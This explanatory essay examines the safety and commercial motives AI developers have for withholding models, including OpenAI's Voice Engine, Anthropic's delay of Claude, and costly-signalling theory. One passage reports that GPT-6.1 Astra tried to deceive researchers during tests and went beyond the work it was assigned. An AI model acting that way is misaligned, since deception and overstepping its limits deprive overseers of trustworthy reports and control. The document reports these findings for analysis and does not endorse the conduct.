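# Safety and Commercial Motives for Withholding AI Models

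## What does it mean to withhold an AI model, and why would a developer do it?

A developer withholds an artificial intelligence (AI) model when it has a working model but does not offer it to the public, or offers the public less than the model can do. An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules that programmers write by hand. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), earn money by letting people use their models.

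Developers who withhold a model often say that they do so for safety. Withholding can also save money, protect a lead over rivals or give the developer time to finish the product, and outsiders seldom learn which reason was decisive. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found a trend towards openness until 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. After that, large companies moved towards keeping their models closed. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that staff were arguing over whether to keep future models in-house permanently.

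### From a trained model to a public one

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides what happens after a model is trained into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can reach. During internal deployment, staff use it in their work while the company monitors it and tests whether it behaves as intended. External deployment makes it available to customers. A company can stop at internal deployment because the model misbehaves with staff, or because it is so useful to them that the company would rather keep it to itself.

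Testing overlaps with internal use. Testers measure what the model can do, including potentially harmful abilities such as breaking into computer systems. Many large developers tie the results to a safety framework, a published policy that states which protections each danger requires before they use or release a model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the general scheme, in which the developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular protections at each one, and is prepared to pause if those protections are missing.

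OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The decision to deploy therefore depends heavily on how the leaders interpret "sufficiently". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable as arguably the hardest step in the process, because the judgement is partly technical and partly moral.

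Safeguards limit misuse of a released model. They include filters that block dangerous requests, identity checks on customers, and monitoring of how people use the model. If testers keep getting past the filters, the developer delays the release. Holding back a model can itself count as a safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that lists staged release among its protections, to give the outside world time to prepare. The same review gave that developer only 25% for proof that its protections were sufficient, partly because the developer had described a way of proving this only for models it did not plan to release.

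Safeguards also cost money. Safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that OpenAI needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

A developer may also withhold a model for commercial reasons, even if it passes every safety test. Running a large model for the public, which engineers call serving it, ties up expensive chips for as long as people use it. The developer has to own or rent enough chips to meet demand, and find a price that covers their cost and that customers will pay.

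To launch a model, the developer picks a date, consults its lawyers and publicity staff, and usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A model that never launches may never get one. The order of these steps varies, and a bad result at one often sends developers back to an earlier one. Gipiškis and colleagues describe safety engineering as a loop that should continue after the product is on the market.

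### The forms that withholding takes

Solaiman places AI releases on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud access, downloadable and fully open. Fully closed systems are not released, and in the extreme case only a select group within the developer knows that the system exists. Other fully closed systems have been announced, as Google's image generator Imagen had been when Solaiman wrote.

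A delayed release can look the same as a refusal to release until the delay ends. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reported a delay, while *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had cancelled the launch. A leak can also cut a planned delay short. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

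In a limited release the developer chooses customers or partners and turns everyone else away, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. One argument for this form is that it gives defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the choice as a game in which a public release hands the newest model to defender and attacker alike, whereas an early release to the defender leaves the attacker one generation behind. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states what the head start must achieve to be worth having:

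*T*<sub>P</sub> < min{*T*<sub>S</sub>, *τ*}

Here *T*<sub>P</sub> is when the chosen defenders finish putting protection in place, *T*<sub>S</sub> is when skilled attackers get an adequate substitute, and *τ* is the date of public release. If *T*<sub>P</sub> is later than either *T*<sub>S</sub> or *τ*, the defenders gain no exclusive period of safety. Leaks are another weakness, because chosen users can share passwords, screens or, if they have them, the weights.

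A developer may also release a model with abilities removed, or sell a weaker version of it. One common way to make a weaker version is distillation, in which engineers train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one. The public may not know that a stronger model exists.

Offering a model through the developer's servers without releasing its weights is a less clear case of withholding. Anyone can use the model, but nobody outside can copy it, take it apart or run it privately. The developer can also monitor use and cut off customers. Specialists call this structured access. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and users can alter or remove the safeguards. A company that sells access to anyone has withheld the weights but not the model, so most disputes about withholding do not concern it. The arguments for keeping the weights private are still much the same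 as those for withholding the whole model, namely that it reduces misuse and leaves competitors less to copy.

### Why a developer might hold back

One reason to withhold a model is the harm it could cause. A developer may fear that other people would misuse it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and Voice Engine, an earlier OpenAI product, could imitate a person's voice from a short recording. The model's own behaviour may also be a concern. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but according to Gangwar, it tried to deceive researchers in tests and went beyond the work they had assigned.

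Other reasons are ordinary business ones. A model may cost too much to serve, as when a video generator uses two dollars of computing to make a clip that customers would pay fifty cents for. A developer may also gain more from secrecy than from sales if a rival could buy access and use the model's answers to train a competing one. Or the model may be unfinished. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and "iteration" covers general improvement as well as safety.

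Developers may also withhold a model because of how outsiders will react. A company that trained an image generator on copyrighted pictures might keep it back until its lawyers have weighed the risk of a lawsuit. A start-up that declares its model too powerful to release, shortly before it looks for investors, may get more attention than an ordinary launch would bring. Governments can also intervene. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. A company may find even a request like this hard to refuse.

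*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits about models good enough to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Participants mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason in 12 transcripts and limited computing capacity in 10. Security, including the wish to stop abilities from spreading, came up in six. One participant argued that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, so a company that uses its chips to serve the public could be giving up more valuable research.

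These are predictions about one kind of model, and the number of people who mention a reason does not measure how much it influences an actual decision. Still, people who know the industry readily named commercial reasons to withhold a model, as well as pressure to release one. The need for investors and revenue comes up in ten transcripts, and one start-up founder remarked, "Holding a model back is expensive."

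### Motive, stated reason and effect

A motive is a consideration that led the decision-makers to withhold a model. A stated reason is the explanation they give in public, and an effect is what happens because of the decision. Any of these can differ from the others.

Developers often give little explanation for withholding a model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) examined ten developers and found that most did not explain how or why they had made certain release decisions. It also notes that companies often defend secrecy about their models by citing market position and public danger together. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), some leading firms have presented stricter licensing as responsible gatekeeping.

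Withholding a model for good reasons may not have the intended effect. Commey points out that it delays only those who have no other route to a similar ability. Well-funded attackers may steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one, while a volunteer who maintains public software can do none of this. In the baseline case of Commey's analysis, attackers need on average about 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43, so restriction gives attackers an advantage in access. These figures are illustrative assumptions, and Commey stresses that restriction may still be the better policy because it also keeps the tool from casual criminals.

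Tarn, an invented company, has both a safety motive and a commercial motive for withholding its new model, which finds flaws in software. Its security staff think criminals would use the model to break into hospitals, and its finance staff have calculated that the company would lose money on every customer.

Suppose the finance staff are wrong, everyone knows it, and Tarn withholds the model because of the danger to hospitals. Its only motive is then safety. If nobody at the meeting cares about the hospitals and the losses decide the matter, its only motive is commercial. If both worries influence the people who decide, Tarn has mixed motives, even if one worry alone would have been enough. The danger to hospitals is a pretext if the executives decide based only on the losses and the press office then writes an announcement about hospitals. That announcement might match, word for word, what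 Tarn would have published if safety had been its motive, and it might even be true that criminals would have attacked hospitals. The danger is still a pretext because it did not drive the decision, even though withholding the model protects the hospitals.

Commey's model of a private laboratory combines profit and harm in one expression, *U* = *π* − *χJ*, and the laboratory prefers the release policy with the highest *U*. Here *π* is its profit under that policy, *J* is the total harm that follows (with later harm counting for less), and *χ* is the share of that harm the laboratory takes into account. A company may have a high *χ* out of conscience, or because it expects lawsuits and lost customers if things go wrong, so even an outsider who knew *χ* exactly could not tell a moral motive from a prudent one.

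The formula also assumes that a laboratory has a single motive. In Tarn's case, the security team, the finance team and the press office could each honestly give a different reason for the same decision. At real companies, researchers and other employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The employees spoke anonymously and the spokespeople spoke for their employers, so their statements are better evidence of disagreement inside the companies than of their leaders' motives. Under a framework like OpenAI's, the staff who assess the danger only advise, and the leaders who make the decision are also responsible for the company's revenue.

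This leaves outsiders with two questions. How can they tell why a developer withheld a model when they have only its announcement and whatever facts leak out? And when withholding the model serves both safety and profit, what follows for the company, its customers and the governments that might regulate it?

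## Why did OpenAI hold back Voice Engine?

Voice Engine is an OpenAI model that reads text aloud and can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI announced it in March 2024 but said it would not release it widely because people could misuse it. Outsiders know more about this decision than about most similar ones, because reporters learned what OpenAI had planned a few weeks before the announcement, and the company has since brought voice copying back on published terms.

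### The feature that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict how a speaker would say a given text. To produce speech, it starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the sound closely matches how the person in the audio sample would say the words. It works for new speakers without retraining.

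OpenAI was earning money from Voice Engine months before it announced the model. In September 2023, Voice Engine began generating the spoken replies in ChatGPT's voice mode. In November, OpenAI offered it to software developers through its application programming interface (API), which lets their programs use OpenAI's models for a fee. Developers could choose from six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. The model was therefore already on sale in 2024, and OpenAI withheld only the option for customers to supply their own recordings.

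Serving costs explain little of OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine. OpenAI was already running the model for ChatGPT users and API customers, and a new voice needed no extra training, so generating speech in a customer's voice should have cost about as much as in a preset one. Poor quality is also an unlikely reason. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times described a clip in which the model's imitation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded indistinguishable from his real speech.

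A small group of partners had been testing Voice Engine privately since late 2023. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the announcement of 29 March, named several. Dimagi used it to coach community health workers in Swahili and other languages, and doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using a video made for a school project. HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, used it to translate its customers' videos. Spotify had tried it on podcasts.

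These partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI monitored use and watermarked the audio with a hidden signal that identifies its source. For any broad release, it also wanted a check that the original speaker was knowingly taking part and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people. It left open "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale".

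### The plan of early March 2024

The announcement gave no sign of how close OpenAI had come to a larger release. In articles from March 2024 and a year later, TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had drafted an announcement dated 7 March 2024, planned to admit about 100 developers, and already set prices. Engadget's *OpenAI says it can clone a voice from just 15 seconds* also reported the price, $15 per million characters of text, and noted that it would probably undercut competitors such as ElevenLabs. A million characters is about 162,500 words, or some 18 hours of speech at 150 words a minute, so the price works out to roughly 83 cents an hour.

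According to Bloomberg, OpenAI told journalists at a briefing in March that up to 100 developers would get Voice Engine through an application process. By the end of the month about ten had it, and the company had dropped the wider roll-out. A spokesperson said OpenAI scaled back after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

OpenAI also applied to trademark the name Voice Engine on 19 March, ten days before the announcement. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024), an Associated Press story, took this as a sign that the company wanted to enter the market for digital voice assistants. Companies do register names they never use, so the filing alone is weak evidence. But the filing, the price and the application process together make it hard to believe that OpenAI had never meant to sell voice copying.

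The 100-developer plan was already a limited release, so in March OpenAI replaced a cautious launch with a more cautious one. An explanation of the decision has to account for that change as well as the general reluctance to let the public copy voices.

### The return as Custom Voices

OpenAI kept the same limit on GPT-4o, a model unveiled in May 2024 that could take in and produce sound directly. It restricted the model to preset voices, citing its cautious approach to Voice Engine. In March 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices, in line with its safety standards. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that month that developers still could not clone a voice.

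The feature returned on 15 December 2025, almost 21 months after the announcement, when OpenAI's *Changelog* offered "Custom voices" to "eligible customers". A week later, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) presented them as a way for companies to speak to customers in their own brand voice. The post said access was limited "to ensure safe use" and told interested customers to contact their account director or the sales team. In September 2026, OpenAI made its voice model GPT-Live-1 available to developers at five cents a minute, but *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) still sent anyone who wanted a custom voice to the sales team.

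On 16 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI gave every API customer another way to make a voice, called prompt-to-voice. The customer describes a voice in words, for instance as a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch, and the model generates one to match. OpenAI's current published terms for the two kinds of voice differ sharply.

| | Voice copied from a recording | Voice made from a description |
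|---|---|---|
| Who can create one | "Eligible" customers, through the sales team | Any API customer |
| What the customer supplies | A consent recording and a sample of up to 60 seconds | A written description |
| Limit per organisation | 20 voices | 100 voices |
| Where it works | GPT-Live and three other speech services | GPT-Live only |

To give consent, the speaker records a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI making a synthetic version of it. The upload fails if they depart from the script, and the voice sample must come from the same person. Customers who describe a voice need no recording, but they may not ask for a child's voice or an imitation of a named person. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent and require them to disclose that the speech is artificial.

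OpenAI's documentation does not state what makes a customer eligible to copy a voice. The published terms are consistent with a sales team checking whether an applicant is trustworthy, or whether the contract is large enough to be worth the effort.

### Election calls and bank checks

OpenAI said it held back Voice Engine because imitation voices carry serious risks, especially in an election year. A recent example was a January 2024 phone call in which a fake Joe Biden told thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The announcement also urged banks to stop using a customer's voice as proof of identity, because a good copy could pass the check.

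OpenAI's restrictions since then fit this concern well. The company now lets any customer design an artificial voice, and since 2 November 2026 any organisation can have GPT-Live place phone calls, but it still restricts copying a real person's voice from a recording. This restriction has also outlasted the model for which OpenAI introduced it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, yet ChatGPT offers them only predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating real people. If OpenAI had used the election merely as an excuse, it would have had little reason to keep the rule for so long and through several changes of technology.

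The timing is harder to explain. The New Hampshire calls took place in January, OpenAI had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, and 2024 was an election year. All of this was known when OpenAI was preparing to admit 100 developers. If danger alone drove the retreat, the company must have become convinced during March that the danger was greater, or its safeguards weaker, than it had thought.

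The election also ended in November 2024, 13 months before OpenAI offered Custom Voices. The worry about banks did not end with the election and could explain the longer wait, as could the time it took to build the consent check. That check meets one of the two conditions OpenAI set in 2024. The current documentation does not mention the other, the no-go list, but OpenAI asked for the list only in the case of broad deployment and could argue that selling to selected customers is not broad deployment.

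### Regulators and reputation

OpenAI also had its standing with governments to protect. Feedback from policymakers, among others, had led it to scale back the release, and in its announcement OpenAI described the preview as in line with the voluntary safety commitments that it and other AI firms had made at the White House in 2023. OpenAI was asking governments to trust it, and a fake call made with its own tool months before a presidential election would have badly damaged that effort. A less famous start-up faced less of this risk.

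In May 2024, two months after OpenAI held back Voice Engine, the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that one of ChatGPT's preset voices sounded like hers, and OpenAI withdrew it. The dispute showed how exposed the company was, and VentureBeat still mentioned it when covering new OpenAI voice models in March 2025. It cannot have influenced the March 2024 decision, but it may have made OpenAI slower to bring voice copying back.

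OpenAI's legal terms support the same conclusion. The company normally agrees to protect API customers against claims that the output infringes intellectual property, but it excludes prompt-to-voice. A customer whose invented voice resembles a real person's therefore has to face the claim without OpenAI's protection. The exclusion suggests that OpenAI's lawyers regard voices as an unusual source of liability. It also shows that OpenAI can release a voice product and pass much of the legal risk to customers by contract. OpenAI could have tried that with its 100 developers in 2024, so fear of lawsuits explains the retreat less well than fear of regulators and bad press, since a contract can't transfer those risks to customers.

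Concern for reputation does not fully explain OpenAI's behaviour either. OpenAI publicised Voice Engine when it could have kept testing it quietly, and a company worried mainly about bad press would have had good reason to say nothing. OpenAI said the preview would alert banks and the public to what was coming. The announcement also advertised how good the product was, and it could serve both purposes without any sales.

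### What rival products were selling

Several start-ups already sold voice cloning when OpenAI announced Voice Engine, some of them to the general public. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a later study by the American non-profit product tester Consumer Reports, found that four of six leading services did not take basic steps to prevent people from cloning a voice without permission. NBC Miami reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the user to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed, so anyone with an account could upload a clip from TikTok or YouTube. Descript did better than the other five, including Resemble AI, which asked for a live recording but could be fooled by a recording played from a computer.

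So a fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could use another company's product. Commey's point about substitutes applies here with some force. One firm's restraint could not protect a bank that accepted voices as proof of identity, because the bank was vulnerable to every cloning product on the market. The planned release would also have had stricter rules than most rival products. OpenAI would have vetted the developers and, if it had kept its existing partners' rules, required each speaker's explicit consent. Ninety more customers on those terms would probably not have added much to the supply of fake voices.

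This estimate doesn't account for OpenAI's size. The 100 developers were probably a first step, and a general release at a low price, through an API that many software firms already used, could have put voice cloning into many more products. A large company's caution is still worthwhile when other services are less careful, but it prevents fewer frauds. The Consumer Reports test also assessed safeguards at only one point in time. It did not measure how many people use each service for fraud, so any estimate of the harm OpenAI avoided is rough.

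Rival products also complicate the commercial explanations. Withholding Voice Engine left customers to ElevenLabs, which would be an odd way for OpenAI to protect its business. By August 2025, VentureBeat was describing a crowded market in which many brands already used OpenAI's competitors and the start-up Hume let people generate an AI version of their own voice. OpenAI offered nothing comparable until that December. Secrecy cannot have been the purpose either, since competitors could already clone voices and OpenAI published a description of how its model worked.

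### Small revenue and a newer model

OpenAI may also have held back Voice Engine because it would have earned too little to justify the work of offering it. At the reported price, if each of the 100 developers had generated 180 hours of speech a month, together they would have paid about $15,000 a month. OpenAI would have had to sell about 1.2 million hours to bring in a million dollars, and that income would also have had to cover checking consent, monitoring use and handling complaints.

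Low expected revenue would have made Voice Engine easier to withhold, but OpenAI still needed a reason to withhold it. By March 2024 it had built the model, chosen a price and briefed the press, and it would have known the likely income while doing so. A poor forecast better explains why nobody at the company fought hard for the launch than why somebody stopped it. Direct income also understates the feature's value, because a business that builds its customer service around its own brand voice may buy much else from the same supplier. Salama made that kind of pitch in a 2025 post, when more companies were buying voice agents. The growth of that market may partly explain why the feature came back when it did.

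Another possible business explanation is that OpenAI was about to replace Voice Engine with GPT-4o, which would have been a good reason not to sign up 100 new customers for the older product. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o about six weeks after announcing Voice Engine and must have known in March that it was coming. The older voice mode used three models in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud. GPT-4o did all of this itself, and The Decoder judged that it appeared to have replaced Voice Engine.

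Yet this explains the fate of the model better than that of the feature. OpenAI could have offered voice copying on the newer audio models as soon as they were ready, but it refused for a year and a half before doing so, and it explained the limit on GPT-4o by the same caution it had shown with Voice Engine. When the company postponed GPT-4o's voice feature for ChatGPT in June 2024, Bloomberg reported that it wanted the model to get better at refusing certain content, and that it was also still improving the user experience and preparing its infrastructure. OpenAI was evidently willing to admit to unfinished work, but it mentioned none in its March statements about Voice Engine, which is slight evidence that readiness was not the obstacle.

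### Why the plan shrank

Concern about impersonation was probably a real motive, but not the only one. Since 2023, OpenAI has controlled real people's voices more tightly than invented ones, across several models and long after the election, and it gave up some business to do so. However, it retreated after outside pressure, when the dangers were already familiar, and the retreat cost it little because the expected income was small and a better model was on its way. Neither serving costs nor secrecy visibly influenced the decision.

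OpenAI has not published the feedback that led it to cut the number of developers from 100 to ten in March 2024. It has named the kinds of people it heard from, but has not said what they told it or how its leaders responded. If they showed OpenAI that its consent rules would fail, or that banks were more vulnerable than it had assumed, then safety drove the decision, much as the company described. If they warned mainly of new regulation or an embarrassing scandal, the company was protecting itself, and the public benefited to the extent that its interests matched the company's. An internal note from those three weeks would probably show which it was, and whether the coming release of GPT-4o had settled the matter before OpenAI consulted anyone outside.

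## Why does holding a model back reveal so little about motive?

OpenAI's retreat over Voice Engine is hard to interpret partly because it cost the company little. Outsiders have some reason to think a developer cares about preventing harm when it gives up a fortune to do so, but not when it gives up nothing, though it may care just as much.

### What the decision implies

Let *G* be the net commercial gain from release, meaning what the developer would earn by releasing now rather than withholding, after serving costs and any advantages it would lose to rivals. Let *H* be the expected harm to other people in dollars, and let *w* be the profit the developer would give up to prevent one dollar of that harm. A developer with *w* = 0 ignores harm to others, and one with *w* = 1 treats it like a loss of its own. The developer withholds when

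*wH* > *G*

This is Commey's expression for a laboratory's interests, *π* − *χJ*, rearranged to compare two policies. *G* is the difference in profit between releasing and withholding, *H* is the difference in harm, and *w* is *χ*. *H* therefore includes only the harm that withholding would prevent, so the voice cloners already on sale in 2024 made *H* smaller for OpenAI.

Suppose the harm *H* is $500 million and the profit *G* is $200 million. The developer withholds the model only if *w* is above 200/500, or 0.4. An outsider who knew both figures and saw the developer withhold the model could conclude that it would give up more than 40 cents of profit to spare other people a dollar of harm. A developer with a *w* of 0.3 also cares about the harm but would release the model.

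Now suppose that the model costs more to run than customers will pay, so that *G* is minus $50 million. The condition becomes *w* > −0.1, which every developer meets unless it actively wants to do harm. A company that would sacrifice 90 cents to avoid a dollar of harm and a company that would sacrifice nothing both withhold the model. The expected harm is still $500 million, so the safety argument for withholding is as good as before, but the decision no longer distinguishes the two companies.

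A small positive *G* is nearly as uninformative. The 100 developers in OpenAI's original plan might together have paid about $180,000 a year. If that was all OpenAI stood to lose, even a company willing to give up only one cent to prevent each dollar of harm would have withheld voice copying if it expected this to prevent more than $18 million of fraud.

Fear of lawsuits can raise *w* just as conscience can. If an outsider instead subtracts the expected damages from *G*, *w* measures only concern beyond self-interest, which is usually what people asking about motive want to know.

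### How far the odds should move

Suppose there are 100 safety-minded developers and 100 purely commercial ones. If release would be profitable, perhaps 90 of the safety-minded developers withhold their models and only 10 of the commercial ones do. An outsider who sees a developer withhold should then be 90% confident that it is safety-minded, because 90 of the 100 that withhold are. If release would lose money, 90 of each group might withhold, and the outsider's confidence should stay at the initial 50%.

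Often the outsider does not know whether release would be profitable. If they think it is equally likely to be profitable or not, they should expect 50 of the 100 commercial developers to withhold on average, along with 90 of the safety-minded ones. Their confidence that a developer who withholds is safety-minded then rises to 90/140, or about 64%.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who thinks only 10% of developers are safety-minded would raise the chance to 50% for a developer that gave up a profitable release. Someone who started at 50% would reach 90%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same decision and still disagree about the company.

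Pirok (1983), in *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*, quotes the social psychologist Harold Kelley's rule that people give a cause less credit for an effect when other causes are present. When a developer has a commercial reason to withhold a model, outsiders should give its safety concern less credit for the decision. But they can discount it too much. In the example, the commercial reason removes the evidence in the developer's favour and returns the outsider's estimate to 50%. To go lower and call the safety reason a pretext, the outsider would need grounds to think that commercial developers withhold more often than safety-minded ones do.

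Doubt about people's motives can also discourage them from doing good. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, by Bénabou and Tirole, develops an economic theory in which rewards for good deeds, whether money or a better image, make observers unsure why people do them. The deeds then earn less esteem, and some people stop doing them. Likewise, a developer that profits from withholding its model gets little credit for it, even if it would have withheld the model at a loss.

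### Why an announcement adds little

A public explanation may not settle the motive behind an ambiguous decision, because it can be what economists call cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and cannot be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision, which then affects them both. They found that such messages can be more informative when the two want more similar things.

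In a small example similar to their model, a developer knows how dangerous a new kind of AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator, who considers every level equally likely, must decide how strictly to control it. The regulator wants strictness to equal the danger. The developer wants it 0.1 higher, because strict rules burden its smaller rivals more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the regulator believed the exact figures the developer reported, the developer would exaggerate. The regulator would learn to subtract the exaggeration, and the developer would then exaggerate more.

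If a developer wants rules 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants, with both measured from 0 to 1, it can credibly send only a vague message. It can report that the danger is below or above 0.3, and the regulator responds with a strictness of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to misreport. If the developer wants strictness at least 0.25 above the danger, the regulator should ignore everything it says, an outcome game theorists call babbling.

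A company's announcement about its motive is weaker evidence than one about danger, because almost any company would like the public to believe it is safety-minded. A company that withheld its model because of the danger will cite the danger, and so will one that withheld it to save money, provided the danger is plausible. Since both make the same announcement, hearing it doesn't change the odds that safety was the motive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem fakeability, meaning how easily somebody can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate.

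Talk can be more reliable if lying carries a penalty, or if the two sides expect to deal with each other again. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of how AI systems report their own uncertainty, summarises later work on both possibilities. In one model it describes, by Sobel, a sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly may be honest for a while to build credibility. This applies to AI developers, who make announcements every few months. However, a record of honesty built for that reason shows that the company wants to be believed, and a purely commercial company wants that too.

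### Signals that cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how an employer can learn about job applicants who all have reason to praise themselves. The applicants' own claims are useless to the employer, but education can help distinguish them, even though it makes no one more productive. Suppose some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A given amount of education, *y*, costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

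A less productive applicant skips education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and a more productive one gets it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then identify every applicant correctly and has no reason to change the rule. This result depends on education costing the more productive group less. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma, however expensive.

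Withholding a profitable model meets Spence's condition. When *G* is $200 million and *H* is $500 million, a purely commercial developer loses $200 million by withholding. A developer with *w* = 1 loses the same money but avoids a harm it counts as a $500 million loss, so it considers itself $300 million better off. When *G* is negative, withholding costs neither developer anything.

A sacrifice is weak evidence of a motive if people without that motive would have made it too. OpenAI's board offered Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the job of chief executive around the time it briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Dubach, in a blog post, calls Amodei's refusal the most expensive signal he could have sent that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was more than "a brand exercise". The job was valuable, but a founder who expected Anthropic to become a very large company, or who simply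 preferred to run his own, would also have refused it, so the refusal is only modest evidence that he was motivated by safety.

### *Decoding Intentions* and the delay of Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI companies in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that advises policymakers on how to judge and communicate intentions. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial losses if it does not follow through.

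The report distinguishes four kinds of cost. Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities. Installment costs fall due later, as when a developer agrees to continuing inspection. Reducible costs come up front, but the developer can earn them back, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret. Scholars of international relations had already applied these categories to governments. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, for example, deals with cases where failing to communicate credibly can lead to war.

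This definition is looser than Spence's, because a company may be penalized for breaking a promise whatever its reasons for making it. The penalty makes the company's conduct easier to predict, which may be all that a government needs, but it is weaker evidence of why the company made the promise.

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers received it well, but according to the report, it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", built on a model that customers were already using. Competitors nevertheless hurried to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews.

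The report contrasts this with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. It says that by accepting a possible loss of revenue, Anthropic avoided "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. The report classes the lost revenue as an installment cost and argues that it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

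The best-known reply came from Altman. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and Futurism, relaying the *New York Times*, reported that Altman reprimanded her in an email, arguing that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, he then allegedly tried to persuade other directors to remove her and misrepresented some of their views to one another. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted, thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner and gaining control of the board.

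None of these replies addresses whether delaying Claude was a costly signal. Anthropic's account partly supports the report. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei later put more emphasis on the danger of an arms race. In an interview reported by NDTV, he said that the decision was "very commercially expensive", that it probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, and that the world probably gained a few months.

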